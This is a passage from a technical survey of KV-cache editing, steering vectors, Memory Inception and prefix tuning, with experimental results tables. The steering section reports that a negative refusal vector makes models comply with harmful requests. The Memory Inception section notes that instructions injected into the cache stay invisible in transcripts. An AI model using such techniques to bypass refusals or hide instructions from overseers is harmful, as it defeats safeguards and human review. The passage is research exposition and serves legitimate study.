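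Cosine similarity is a lenient measure, because two long lists of scores can have a similarity near 1 even when their highest entries differ. The tasks were also an easy test. A typical segment gave a complete refund rule that didn't depend on anything earlier, so the model lost little by processing it alone. The order's status came after the rule, in text that the model processed normally.

Li attributes the remaining error to the seam, where the first tokens would normally have attended to the preceding text. In one test on Llama-3.1-8B, repairing only the first token raised the cosine similarity from 0.94 to 0.994. But every token in the segment lacks that context, which doesn't explain why the first one matters most. Another explanation is that the first token of any text tends to become an attention sink. A segment processed alone would therefore put an extra sink in the middle of the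 prompt, and recomputing that one token would remove it.

The loss is larger when one passage depends on another. Li split a stored profile so that one block named the setting that governed a request and another gave the setting's value. When Llama-3.1-8B processed the blocks separately, its decisions agreed with full processing in 46% of 80 cases, compared with 76% when both facts were in one block. Splitting two unrelated facts caused a loss of only 4 points in a test on Mistral-7B.

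Pustovit tested combinations of two saved texts on 200 questions that require linking facts from different paragraphs.

| Method | Accuracy on Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|
| Process both texts in one pass | 84.0% |
| Process each alone and join the caches | 78.0% |
| Process the second after loading the first | 84.5% |

Pustovit attributes the six-point loss to positions, since both texts started at position 0 in the joined cache. The third method corrects the positions, but the model also processes the second text while attending to the first, which gives the second text's entries the context they lacked. The table therefore can't show how much of the loss came from positions and how much from missing context. The third method is ordinary prefill in two steps, and its half-point difference from a single pass is one question in 200.

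Ikeda and colleagues separate the two better because they corrected only the positions. They ran gpt-oss-120b, a much larger model than the others here, with documents it had processed earlier under a different system prompt. The scores measure word overlap with the right answer, from 0 to 1.

| Test | Documents a question needs | No documents | Full processing | Moved entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
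| QASPER | One | 0.04 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| HotpotQA | Several | 0.11 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | Several | 0.12 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| MuSiQue | Several | 0.11 | 0.61 | 0.40 |

Moving a single document did not lower the score, but scores fell by 15 to 38% on questions that required combining documents. Replacing the 80-token system prompt in front of the documents with one of 2,016 tokens lowered the question-answering scores by at most 0.04. The stored entries therefore mostly lacked information from the other documents. On another benchmark, Ikeda and colleagues saved the whole context as one segment, so its parts had been processed together, and the average score was 0.43, compared with 0.45 for full processing. Removing irrelevant documents from the multi-document tests recovered part of the loss. The model still answered many of the multi-document questions, presumably by combining the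 documents when it processed the question.

Moved entries can also carry too much context. If the model first processes a shared document after one user's private text, the document's entries may reflect that text, and reusing them for another user could leak it. Ikeda and colleagues therefore compute each document's entries in a separate request that contains nothing from any user.

A saved segment can go stale like any other part of the cache. Li changed a field inside a spliced segment in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B and found the same pattern as in an ordinary prompt. Overwriting the field recovered about 0.05 of the decision, and an appended correction recovered the most. Hybrid models are harder because software can splice their attention entries but must still run the segment's tokens through the recurrent layers.

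### Cache edits and weight edits

Developers can also change what a model treats as true by editing its weights. A cache edit affects only the conversations that use that cache and ends when the software discards the cache or rebuilds it from the original text, whereas a weight edit affects every conversation until someone reverses it. Li compared the two on Llama-3.1-8B with an order whose status changed from pending to shipped, so the agent should refuse to cancel it. The weight edits were a LoRA fine-tune and ROME, a method that changes one feed-forward weight matrix to replace a fact. Both produced the refusal, but the model then also refused to cancel all eight test orders that were still pending, and five of ten unrelated decisions changed. The cache edit, which overwrote the field and appended a correction, changed no other decisions and took 0.11 seconds, compared with 3 to 6 seconds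 for each weight edit. The test favored cache edits because the order's status concerned only one customer. A weight edit would be better suited to a fact that has changed for everyone, which would otherwise have to go into every cache separately. Among cache edits, an appended correction lasts longest because it is part of the text that the model processes again whenever the software rebuilds the cache.

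## Steering a model by adding vectors to the cache

Steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its activations rather than by appending text, usually to bring out a general tendency such as refusing requests or reasoning step by step. Most researchers add the vector to the residual stream while the model runs. A few add it to keys and values already in the cache, which takes only one edit per prompt.

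### Activation steering

Adding a vector to the residual stream is known as activation steering, and the usual way to find the vector is to compare two sets of examples. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, used 128 harmful requests and 128 harmless ones. They recorded the residual vector at one layer, at a template token after the request, and subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one to get a vector $s$. While the model runs, the software replaces the residual vector $h$ at that layer with

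$$h+\alpha s$$

at every prompt token and every new token. A positive strength $\alpha$ makes the model refuse harmless requests, and a negative one makes it comply with harmful ones.

Cheng and colleagues then tested whether the vector changes which positions the attention heads attend to or what they retrieve from them. They steered three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters while keeping every attention score the same as without steering. Performance fell by only 8.83%, so the steering worked mainly through the values. The study covers only refusal.

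### What steering leaves in the cache

If the software adds a vector to the output of layer 15 at one token, layers 16 and above compute that token's keys and values from the changed residual vector. These entries stay in the cache after the software stops adding the vector, and later tokens can attend to them. Steering may also change the next word the model writes, which then becomes part of the text. An effect that outlasts the steering could therefore come from the altered entries, the altered text or both.

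Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, tested how briefly a model can be steered. They added the vector only at the last prompt token or, in some runs, also at a few tokens after it. Across four models and five tasks, this often kept much of the effect of steering every token and did less harm to general abilities. It even changed the format of final answers that the models wrote after a stretch of reasoning.

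They also prove that changing one existing token can have the same effect on an attention head as adding a prompt token. Suppose a query scores 2 with an existing entry whose value is (1, 0), and would score 1 with an added entry whose value is (0, 1). Together the two entries contribute $e^2+e^1=10.1$ to the sum in the softmax, and the weighted average of their values is (0.73, 0.27). Changing the existing entry so that it has a score of $\ln 10.1=2.31$ and the value (0.73, 0.27) gives the same output as adding the second entry, whatever else is in the cache.

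One added vector can produce that key and value if some change to the residual vector shifts the score without affecting the value. For a different query the match may only be approximate, with an error that grows at most in proportion to the query's distance from those that match exactly. The result covers one layer with the rest of the context fixed, and Zhu and Zhu don't claim that steering and prompting are equivalent for a whole model.

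Other evidence suggests that the first generated tokens matter a lot. *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (2026) steered features related to reasoning in Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K. Without steering, the model's most likely first tokens included "$" and "16", so it was about to answer immediately. Steering a single feature worked best at the first generated token and had almost no effect when it started later. With ten features, the effect declined more gradually as steering started later.

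Vitenko (2026), in *VERS*, steered Qwen3-1.7B only at the paragraph breaks in its written reasoning, to make it check its work less often. The added vector had the same norm as the residual vector. On the full GSM8K test, the model wrote 45.8% fewer tokens and its accuracy fell by 0.82 percentage points. On competition problems, accuracy fell by 3 to 7 points at every model size tested. Most tokens are unsteered, so the effect must reach them through the cache entries at the breaks or through the text generated after them. An experimenter could separate the two by keeping the steered text and recomputing its cache entries without the vector.

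How strongly a vector can be added without corrupting the model's output depends on which tokens receive it. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) raised the strength until the output became corrupted.

| Steered tokens | Gemma: maximum strength | Llama: maximum strength |
|---|---|---|
| Last prompt token | 50 | 80 |
| All output tokens | 50 | 80 |
| All prompt tokens | 5 | 5 |
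| All tokens | 3 | 3 |

Steering every prompt token may have a low limit because a new token can then take in the vector from every position it attends to. But the number of altered entries can't be the whole explanation, because steering all output tokens also alters more entries as the answer grows, and the models tolerated that just as well as steering a single token.

### Cache steering

Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025), in *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs*, skip the residual stream and edit the stored entries directly. Their main aim was to make small models reason step by step. The method has six steps:

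1. Build pairs of prompts that contain the same worked examples and the same question. In the positive prompt, the examples include reasoning steps. In the negative prompt, they give only the answers.
2. Run the model on each prompt and record the last token's key and value at every layer.
3. Subtract the negative prompt's vectors from the positive prompt's, and average the differences over all pairs.
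4. Process a new prompt as usual, with a neutral token such as a line break added at the end.
5. Add the averaged vectors, multiplied by a chosen strength, to the entries of the token before the line break at every layer.
6. Generate the answer without any further change.

For $N$ pairs, the vectors for layer $l$ are

$$S^k_l=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(k^{+}_{i,l}-k^{-}_{i,l}\right),\qquad S^v_l=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(v^{+}_{i,l}-v^{-}_{i,l}\right)$$

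and the edit is

$$K^*_l=K_l+c^k S^k_l,\qquad V^*_l=V_l+c^v S^v_l$$

where $c^k$ and $c^v$ are the strengths for keys and values. Without the added line break, the model would choose the first word of its answer before the software could make the edit.

Belitsky and colleagues tested six models with 360 million to 8 billion parameters on four benchmarks: GSM8K, ARC-Challenge (school science), CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) and PIQA (how physical objects behave). The table gives the average difference in accuracy, in percentage points, between cache steering and each alternative over the six models. The prompt was "Let's think step by step".

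| Benchmark | Against no intervention | Against the prompt | Against activation steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | +2.6 | +1.5 | +2.0 |
| PIQA | +1.6 | −0.7 | +1.2 |
| CommonsenseQA | +1.0 | +0.5 | +1.6 |
| GSM8K | +0.1 | −1.7 | −0.5 |

Cache steering beat the unsteered model in 20 of the 24 combinations of model and benchmark when the models always chose the most likely token. With random sampling, it did so in 14. It beat the prompt in 13 of 24, so the two are about equally accurate.

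Cache steering has a clearer effect on how the models answer. Averaged over the benchmarks, Llama-3.1-8B wrote 297 tokens per answer with cache steering, 175 with the prompt and 156 with neither. On GSM8K, however, answer length changed little for most models. Belitsky and colleagues suggest that the models had already learned to reason step by step on such problems, which would also explain why accuracy barely changed there.

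On Llama-3.1-70B, cache steering raised accuracy on a subset of MATH, a set of competition problems, from 66.2% to 73.6%, while the prompt lowered it to 62.7%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions, cache steering and the prompt each raised accuracy from 40.4% to 44.9%, or nine more correct answers.

The vectors can also steer a model's style of reasoning. SmolLM2-360M was tested with a separate vector for each of five styles, on only 20 questions per style. It followed the intended structure in 90 to 95% of its answers for three styles, including reasoning by analogy, but in only 35% for a style that states a strategy first and 15% for one that labels its premises. Some of the failed answers repeated the word "Strategy:" in a loop.

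### Comparison with activation steering

Cache steering was more accurate than activation steering in 19 of the 24 combinations. It was also faster, taking about 10 milliseconds per token, the same as an unsteered model, while activation steering took about 15. But the tuning may have favoured cache steering. Belitsky and colleagues tried different numbers of pairs and worked examples for their own method. For activation steering, they used a fixed 200 pairs and five examples, and searched over three strengths and a few middle layers.

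They argue that cache steering is more stable because the effects of activation steering compound. A vector added at one layer changes what the higher layers compute, and the vector is added again at the next token. A stored entry goes through no further layers, so the software can edit the entries at every layer without the edits affecting one another. Some compounding remains, because attention adds the edited values to a new token's computation at every layer. Each addition changes the computation in the layers above, which also alters the entries stored for that token.

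### Sensitivity to strength and layer

Belitsky and colleagues tested how sensitive the method is to its settings, using Llama-3.2-1B on ARC-Challenge. Varying $c^k$ from 0 to 0.4 made little difference, and accuracy was highest, at 56.4%, with $c^k$ at 0.3. Accuracy peaked at 55.0% with $c^v$ at 6 and fell below 52% when $c^v$ rose beyond 8. Changing the number of pairs from 100 to 1,000 gave 53.1 to 55.7%. They call the method robust, but most of these results are within two or three points of the unsteered model's 53.7%, so the stability partly reflects how little steering changed accuracy in this test.

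The best value strengths ranged from 1 to 3 on GSM8K and from 4 to 10 on the other benchmarks. The key strength was zero in nearly all the runs behind the main results, so those results come almost entirely from editing values.

Rotary encoding may be one reason the key vectors added so little. The positive prompts are longer than the negative ones because they include reasoning steps, so their last tokens come at later positions and the keys there are rotated differently. The averaged key difference therefore mixes the intended contrast with a difference in position. Values don't have this problem because rotary encoding isn't applied to them.

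The researchers edited every layer and didn't test which layers mattered.

### Changing only the values

Pustovit reports a sharper contrast between keys and values in *Knowledge Packs*. The aim was to make Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B write more defensive code, meaning code that checks its inputs and handles errors. The vector came from 30 pairs of code examples, one careful and one careless, with the same structure and variable names. The edit is

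$$V^*_l=V_l+\alpha\,(V^{\text{good}}_l-V^{\text{bad}}_l),\qquad K^*_l=K_l$$

When Pustovit changed only the values at a strength of 1, all of the outputs were still valid code. Changing the keys as well reduced that to 27%. The table shows how the effect changed with strength. The score counts signs of defensive coding, from 0 to 9, averaged over 15 tasks.

| Strength | Qwen3-8B: score | Qwen3-8B: valid output | Llama-3.1-8B: score | Llama-3.1-8B: valid output |
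|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 100% | 1.47 | 100% |
| 1 | 1.13 | 100% | 2.00 | 100% |
| 1.5 | 1.60 | 100% | 2.47 | 100% |
| 2 | 1.93 | 100% | 2.33 | 100% |
| 3 | 0.40 | 20% | 1.93 | 100% |
| 5 | 0.00 | 27% | 1.33 | 93% |
| 7 | 0.00 | 0% | 0.20 | 27% |

Qwen3-8B's output broke down abruptly at a strength just above the one that worked best. Llama lost most of the benefit before it began producing mostly invalid code at strength 7. A strength that doesn't break one model's output can therefore break another's.

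Putting the examples in the prompt as text gave scores of 3.67 on Qwen and 3.80 on Llama. The best steering achieved about 43% of the gain from the prompted examples in each model.

Pustovit also steered a third of the layers at a time. On Qwen3-8B, steering the middle 12 of the 36 layers scored 1.93, the same as steering all of them. Steering the early layers scored 1.20, and steering the late ones scored 0.67, close to the unsteered 0.60. On Llama, the middle layers scored 2.27 and the early ones 1.33, while the late ones scored 1.47, the same as the unsteered model. With 15 tasks, these averages are noisy. In a later experiment, a defensive-coding vector at the same strength scored only 1.27 on Qwen3-8B, against an unsteered score of 0.40.

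The last experiment added a vector for formal writing to a cache that also held the paragraphs needed to answer 200 questions. The table compares this method with giving the model both the paragraphs and the style instruction as text.

| Method | Right answers | Formality score |
|---|---|---|
| Stored paragraphs, no steering | 72.5% | 0.20 |
| Steering at 0.7 | 73.0% | 0.24 |
| Steering at 1 | 67.0% | 0.25 |
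| Steering at 2 | 40.5% | 0.32 |
| Paragraphs and style instruction as text | 77.5% | 0.26 |

Mild steering did not reduce accuracy, but the text instruction produced slightly more formal answers than steering at 1 did, and accuracy was 10.5 percentage points higher with the instruction.

### Memory Inception

Software can also insert new entries into the cache instead of adding a vector to existing ones. In *Memory Inception*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use the model's own weights to turn a written instruction into keys and values, which they make available only at selected layers. The visible prompt doesn't change, and unlike learned prefixes, the method needs no training. A calibration run finds the heads whose queries match the inserted text most strongly relative to a text describing the opposite behaviour, and the software attaches the entries there. It stores the keys without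 rotation, so they stay at the same apparent distance from every new token.

In ordinary attention, a long prompt would take weight from a short inserted text just by having more entries. Liu and colleagues therefore treat the prompt and the inserted text as groups and divide the attention between the groups first:

$$w_b=\frac{e^{\beta_b}}{\sum_{b'}e^{\beta_{b'}}},\qquad \beta_b=\ln\!\left(\frac{1}{M_b}\sum_{m=1}^{M_b}e^{s_m}\right)+c_b$$

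Here $M_b$ is the number of entries in group $b$, $s_m$ are their scores, and $c_b$ is a bonus that the designers can set. If the prompt and the inserted text match the query equally well, each gets half the attention. A bonus of 2.3 for the inserted text raises its share to 91%.

In two published examples, the inserted text received about 91% of the attention at the selected heads. This doesn't show that the model would favour the text without help, because the method chooses heads that already match it and can add a bonus. In the Qwen3 version, the software also uses an artificial score for the prompt instead of computing the real one.

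In the first tests, models were steered towards one of five personality traits, then answered a standard questionnaire or wrote free text. The score is the change in the chosen trait minus the average drift in the other four, so higher is better.

| Task and model | Unsteered | Prompt | Activation steering | Memory Inception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.19 | 0.78 |
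| Questionnaire, Qwen3-30B | 0.00 | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| Free text, Llama-3.1-8B | −0.98 | −0.52 | −0.87 | −0.60 |
| Free text, Qwen3-30B | −0.81 | 0.26 | −0.93 | 0.44 |

Memory Inception beat activation steering in all four rows and beat prompting in two of them. Prompting moved the chosen trait further on both questionnaires, but it also changed the other traits more.

One test used long conversations in which the user asked for a different style partway through. On Qwen3-30B, Memory Inception followed the change better than a prompt written only at the start, scoring 0.82 against 0.44, but judges rated its replies lower, at 7.75 out of 10 against 8.54. The initial prompt is a weak baseline because it described the old style. When Liu and colleagues replaced the instruction at the moment of the change, prompting scored higher than Memory Inception in 12 of 18 combinations of style change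 and conversation length.

To improve reasoning, Memory Inception inserted general advice on solving problems into the cache. A larger model had written the advice from a few worked examples. On PHYSICS, which contains university-level problems, Qwen3-30B scored 76.9% with Memory Inception, 75.4% with the same advice in the prompt and 73.9% without it. On HARDMath, which contains applied mathematics problems, it scored 63.8% with Memory Inception, 67.3% with the advice in the prompt and 60.8% without it.

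The storage saved depends on the number of layers and entries:

$$\text{ratio}=\frac{L\,T}{L_{\text{sel}}\,S}$$

A prompt of $T$ tokens is stored in all $L$ layers, while $S$ inserted entries are stored in only the $L_{\text{sel}}$ selected layers. Using 5 of Qwen3-30B's 48 layers reduces storage by a factor of 9.6 if there is one entry per prompt token. Liu and colleagues report reductions by a factor of 6.4 in one long-context test and up to 118 on PHYSICS. With five layers, a factor of 118 would also require using only about one entry for every 12 prompt tokens. These figures are calculated storage, not measured memory use.

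Some behaviours also require steering more layers than others. One layer was enough to make Qwen3-30B more agreeable, but making it more neurotic took at least ten. Liu and colleagues acknowledge the risk that someone reading the transcript wouldn't know the model had received instructions, because these never appear in the conversation.

### What a successful vector shows

If adding a vector to a cache entry changes the output as intended, this shows that the entry can influence the behaviour, but not that the model normally stores the behaviour there. For the same reason, a successful transplant doesn't show that an entry is necessary.

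With $c^v$ at 1, the edit moves an entry by the average difference between the two kinds of prompt, so the result may still resemble an entry the model could produce. Belitsky and colleagues needed 4 to 10 times that difference on three of their four benchmarks. An edit that large could work by pushing a head's output much further than any ordinary prompt does.

The layer results have the same limitation. Steering the middle layers changed coding style most, but a change there has many more layers above it in which to take effect than a change in the last third. The middle layers may therefore be the best place to intervene even if ordinary prompts spread information about style across all the layers.

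Removing a vector tests more directly than adding one whether the model uses it. In Li's decision experiments, adding the direction that separated two conclusions shifted the decision, but removing that direction from a clean run left most of the decision intact.

The equivalent test for cache steering would start from a prompt whose worked examples include reasoning, which already makes the model reason step by step. The experimenter would subtract $S^v$ from the last token's values and see whether the reasoning stops. If it continues, the model must be getting the pattern from somewhere else, perhaps by attending to the examples directly. Adding random vectors of the same length, as Vitenko did for activation steering, would show how much of the effect any change of that size produces.

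## Prefix tuning, soft prompts and other learned entries

Cache steering adds an averaged difference to entries the model computed. Gradient descent can instead learn whole entries from scratch. It starts from initial numbers, measures the frozen model's error with them in its cache, and adjusts them step by step to reduce that error. The result is a short block of learned entries, usually placed before the prompt. Developers use such blocks mainly as a lightweight substitute for fine-tuning, because each task needs only its own block and all tasks share one set of weights.

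### Soft prompts and prefixes

A soft prompt is a series of trained vectors that take the place of rows from the model's lookup table. These "virtual tokens" pass through all the layers like ordinary tokens, so the model still computes their keys and values. Prefix tuning skips that computation and trains the keys and values of every layer directly. Li and Liang (2021), in *Prefix-Tuning*, introduced it with this equation:

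$$h_i=\begin{cases}P_\theta[i,:] & \text{if position } i \text{ is in the prefix}\\ \mathrm{LM}_\phi(z_i,h_{<i}) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $h_i$ collects the keys and values of all layers at position $i$, $z_i$ is the token there, and $\phi$ stands for the model's weights. At ordinary positions the model computes the entries as usual, while at prefix positions the software copies them from a trained table $P_\theta$. Training looks for the table that makes the desired output most probable:

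$$\max_\theta \sum_{i\in Y}\log p_\phi(z_i\mid h_{<i})$$

The sum covers the positions $Y$ of the output. The weights $\phi$ stay fixed, and only $\theta$ changes.

In the medium-sized GPT-2, which has 24 layers, each position has a key and a value of 1,024 numbers per layer, counting all heads together. A prefix of ten positions therefore has

$$24\times 10\times 2\times 1{,}024 = 491{,}520$$

trainable numbers, about 0.14% of the model's 345 million weights. A soft prompt of the same length has 10,240.

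Li and Liang found that training $P_\theta$ directly was unstable and very sensitive to the learning rate, so they trained a smaller table, with 512 numbers per position, and a feed-forward network that expands each row to full size. After training, they kept the expanded table and discarded the network. If the network's last layer has 512 inputs, that layer needs about 25 million weights, roughly 50 times as many as the prefix, so the method saves storage but not training memory. With that many weights, the network can in principle produce any ten rows, so it probably helps by making training easier rather than by ruling out bad prefixes. Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) show in *Revisiting Prefix-tuning* that training can estimate the prefix from fewer examples because the network computes the key and the value from the same small row.

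### How well the first prefixes worked

Li and Liang's main task was to turn a small data table, such as "name: Starbucks | type: coffee shop", into a sentence. The BLEU scores below measure word overlap with reference texts. The adapter, another lightweight method, inserts small trained layers into the model, here with as many parameters as the prefix.

| Method, GPT-2 medium | E2E (restaurants) | WebNLG, familiar topics | WebNLG, new topics | DART (mixed topics) |
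|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning all weights | 68.2 | 64.2 | 27.7 | 46.2 |
| Adapter | 66.3 | 54.5 | 45.1 | 42.4 |
| Prefix tuning | 69.7 | 62.9 | 45.6 | 46.4 |

The prefix roughly matched full fine-tuning and did much better on topics missing from the training data. The adapter did too, so the advantage probably comes from leaving the original weights unchanged. On news summaries, where the inputs were about 17 times longer, prefix tuning fell slightly behind fine-tuning even with a much larger prefix.

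On E2E, Li and Liang also tried training only the input vectors. This soft prompt scored 62.2 with ten positions and 61.9 with twenty, compared with 69.7 for the full prefix. Training the upper layers' entries directly therefore mattered, and adding positions did not make up for its absence.

*Prefix-Tuning* also tests placing the trained entries between the data table and the output. The causal mask then stops them from affecting the data table's entries, so they can only influence the tokens the model writes. Scores fell only to between 66.7 and 67.9. The prefix therefore seems to work mostly because the output tokens attend to it, and only a little by changing how the model encodes the input.

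### Why no text may produce a learned entry

In an ordinary run, the key and the value at one layer both come from the same residual vector $x$, after rescaling:

$$k=W_K\,x,\qquad v=W_V\,x$$

In GPT-2 medium, the residual vector $x$, the key $k$ and the value $v$ each have 1,024 numbers. If $W_K$ is invertible, the key determines $x$, so the value has to be $W_V W_K^{-1}k$. For example, if each vector were a single number, with $W_K=2$ and $W_V=3$, a key of 4 would mean that $x=2$, and the value would have to be 6. Prefix tuning can set the key to 4 and the value to 5, a pair that no $x$ produces. In general, a key and a value of length $d$ impose $2d$ conditions on the $d$ numbers of $x$, so almost no freely chosen pair has a preimage, meaning a residual vector that would produce it.

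Grouped-query models have shorter keys and values, which impose fewer conditions on the hidden state. A layer's keys and values impose 2,048 conditions on the 2,560 entries of the hidden state in Gemma 3 4B, and 2,048 on 4,096 entries in Llama-3.1-8B. In both models, if one ignores the rescaling, many hidden states would therefore produce almost any given key-value pair at a single layer.

Almost no freely trained prefix could come from a soft prompt, because a soft prompt's entries in every layer are computed from the same input vectors. In Gemma 3 4B, a soft-prompt vector has 2,560 numbers, and together with any earlier positions it determines all 69,632 numbers in its position's entries across 34 layers. Ordinary text is more limited still, because a first-layer entry depends only on the token, apart from the rotation of the key. Gemma's vocabulary allows only about 262,000 such entries,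 and a trained entry would match one of them only by coincidence.

This argument is about stored states, so a text might still lead the model to the same output. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023) compared outputs in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* They gave LLaMA-7B each of its 32,000 tokens as a one-token prompt and got 24,426 different completions. By varying one virtual token instead, they found 46,812 different sequences of ten tokens without searching exhaustively. One trained vector can therefore produce more different outputs than one real token, although a longer text might produce the same sequences.

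Petrov and colleagues define prefix tuning a little differently from Li and Liang. In their version, training learns one input vector per layer and position, and the model computes the key and value from it. Each key-value pair therefore has a preimage at its own layer, although the vector at one layer needn't be what the model would compute from the vectors at the layer before. Their theory, described next, doesn't depend on this difference, because it concerns the attention weights that the prompt's own tokens receive.

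### What a prefix can't change in its own layer

Take the earlier example of three tokens with attention weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, from scaled scores of 2, 1 and 0. A learned entry with a score of 2 takes 40% of the attention, and the three tokens now get 0.40, 0.15 and 0.05. Each has lost the same proportion, so the first still gets 2.7 times as much as the second. Petrov and colleagues prove this in general. If the learned entry takes a share $\alpha_i$ of the attention at position $i$, the head's output is

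$$t_i^{\text{prefix}}=(1-\alpha_i)\,t_i+\alpha_i\,\mu$$

where $t_i$ is the output without the prefix and $\mu$ is the learned value. The prefix scales the ordinary output down and adds a fixed vector, and the input affects only how much of that vector it gets. Several learned entries can add a mixture of several vectors. In the prefixes that Petrov and colleagues trained, however, attention was divided among the learned entries in nearly the same way for every input, so most of that extra freedom went unused.

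Fine-tuning can change which tokens match by changing the query and key matrices. Petrov and colleagues trained a model with one layer and one head to sort digits in ascending order, then tried to teach it descending order. Full fine-tuning reached 85% accuracy, and prefix tuning reached 0%. The formula nearly guarantees this result for a single layer, because a model that has learned to attend to the smallest digits first can't learn to attend to the largest first through prefix tuning.

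They also trained a small model on four tasks (sorting in ascending order, sorting in descending order, adding one and adding two) without indicating which one to do. Without a prefix, the model had about 25% accuracy on each task. A prefix trained for one task raised accuracy on that task to between 90% and 98%. The added vector seems to select among computations that the heads carry out anyway.

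A 40-layer model trained on the same four tasks then had to learn two new ones. With a prefix, it reached 93% on sorting and adding one, a combination of familiar tasks, but 1% on replacing each digit with the number of times it occurs. The failure on the counting task is more informative than the sorting result, because the model had many layers above the first prefix entries, and two layers with two heads are enough to solve the task exactly.

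### Effects on the layers above

A prefix at one layer changes the residual vectors that the next layer uses for its queries and keys, so it can change attention there. Petrov and colleagues worked out the next layer's scores in a simplified model without feed-forward parts, residual connections or rescaling. Apart from a constant factor, the score between positions $i$ and $j$ is

$$\alpha_i\alpha_j\,\mu^\top H\mu+\alpha_j(1-\alpha_i)\,t_i^\top H\mu+\alpha_i(1-\alpha_j)\,\mu^\top H t_j+(1-\alpha_i)(1-\alpha_j)\,t_i^\top H t_j$$

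where $H$ combines the next layer's query and key matrices. Only the last term compares the contents of the two positions, and it is the original comparison scaled down. The term with $\mu^\top H t_j$ raises or lowers the score of position $j$ whichever token is asking. A prefix could therefore make the next layer attend more to numbers in general, but it couldn't introduce a new rule for which word should attend to which.

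In real models, the feed-forward layers between attention layers can turn a fixed added vector into effects that depend on the input, so the formula doesn't strictly limit a deep model.

### Prefixes as lookup tables

The same three researchers proved an apparently opposite result a few months later. *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator* (2024) shows that a prefix can make a single attention head approximate any continuous function on a sphere as closely as desired.

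The construction uses attention as a lookup table. Suppose four learned keys point north, east, south and west, and each value holds the answer for its direction. A query pointing 20 degrees east of north has a dot product of 0.94 with the north key and 0.34 with the east key. If the scores are ten times these numbers, the north entry gets more than 99% of the attention, and the head returns its answer. Adding keys makes the table finer. Because each token attends to the prefix, the head never has to change how the prompt's tokens attend to one another, so the two results don't conflict.

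Such a table needs many entries to be precise. For a function on a circle that changes by at most 1 per radian, keeping the error below 0.01 takes about 314 equally spaced keys if the head returns the nearest answer. On the surface of a ball, the same spacing takes about 30,000, and a model's residual vectors have thousands of dimensions. Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, show that the relevant dimension is that of the set of inputs that actually occur, which can be much smaller. By solving linear equations, they find a soft prompt that makes a one-layer attention network with random weights average stored answers according to their distance from the input. The network can then approximate any function whose output changes gradually enough, so in principle the knowledge can be stored entirely in the learned prompt.

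Petrov (2025), in *Universal In-context Approximation*, lists the assumptions behind his universal results. The proofs use conveniently chosen weights rather than trained ones, ignore rounding, and leave out residual connections. They also rely on making inputs arbitrarily large, which the rescaling in real models prevents. He leaves open whether gradient descent would ever produce such a model. *Ask, and it shall be given* proves a similar existence result for ordinary prompts, showing that a single finite transformer can compute any computable function if it gets the right prompt.

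In *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) treat a trained model as a predictor that weighs up the tasks it saw in training, and a prompt as evidence about which task applies. If an ideal predictor has only seen coins that land heads between 30% and 70% of the time, no sequence of flips will make it predict heads with a probability of 90%. Only a change to the weights could do that. A trained prefix is not limited to evidence that text could provide, so it might push a real network past this limit, but the model would then be outside the conditions it was trained in.

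### Why prefix tuning fell behind low-rank tuning

LoRA, the low-rank method described earlier, has largely replaced prefix tuning for modern models. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PrefixMemory-Tuning*, attribute this to the prefix and the prompt competing for attention. If each of 32 learned entries matches a query as well as each prompt token does, the entries together get half the attention with a 32-token prompt but only 0.4% with an 8,000-token prompt. A longer prefix helps with long prompts but takes attention away from short ones. Memory Inception, a steering method from the previous section, avoids this problem by first dividing attention between the added entries and the prompt.

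Wang and colleagues move the learned part out of the softmax. They start from separate averages over the prompt and the prefix, and then approximate the prefix's average with a function $\phi$ of the query multiplied by a matrix. Ordinary learned entries would give the matrix $\sum_j \phi(k_j)v_j^\top$, a sum of key-value products like the recurrent state in Qwen3.5. The researchers train the matrix $M$ freely instead, which leads to

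$$\text{output}_i=\frac{\sum_{j\le i}e^{s_{ij}}v_j}{\sum_{j\le i}e^{s_{ij}}}+\phi(q_i)^\top M$$

where $s_{ij}$ is the ordinary attention score. The second term doesn't shrink as the prompt grows, but it is no longer a set of cache entries. It works like a small extra network in each layer.

They tested the method on two chat models, Llama 2 7B and Qwen2.5-3B, with one training example per class. The tasks were to choose among 28 emotions, 14 encyclopedia topics and six possible answers to questions about dates. The table gives accuracy in percent.

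| Method | Emotions: Llama | Emotions: Qwen | Topics: Llama | Topics: Qwen | Dates: Llama | Dates: Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix tuning, 32 positions | 5.6 | 21.2 | 61.3 | 82.0 | 21.3 | 52.0 |
| LoRA | 36.2 | 26.8 | 90.1 | 89.5 | 67.4 | 61.4 |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 32.7 | 37.8 | 92.6 | 94.4 | 38.8 | 67.4 |
| PrefixMemory-Tuning | 45.2 | 37.3 | 92.7 | 96.9 | 71.2 | 76.6 |

PrefixMemory-Tuning scored on average 29.4 points higher than prefix tuning and 8.1 points higher than LoRA. An improved version of LoRA came within about 3 points of it. With prefix tuning, Llama scored only slightly above chance on two of the three tasks. The learning rate may be partly responsible, since Wang and colleagues describe a fixed rate of 0.00002 and Li and Liang had found prefix training very sensitive to the learning rate. Wang and colleagues also give the LoRA rank as 64, but the accuracies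 match the rank 32 row in their appendix. The rank made little difference, so the comparison probably still holds.

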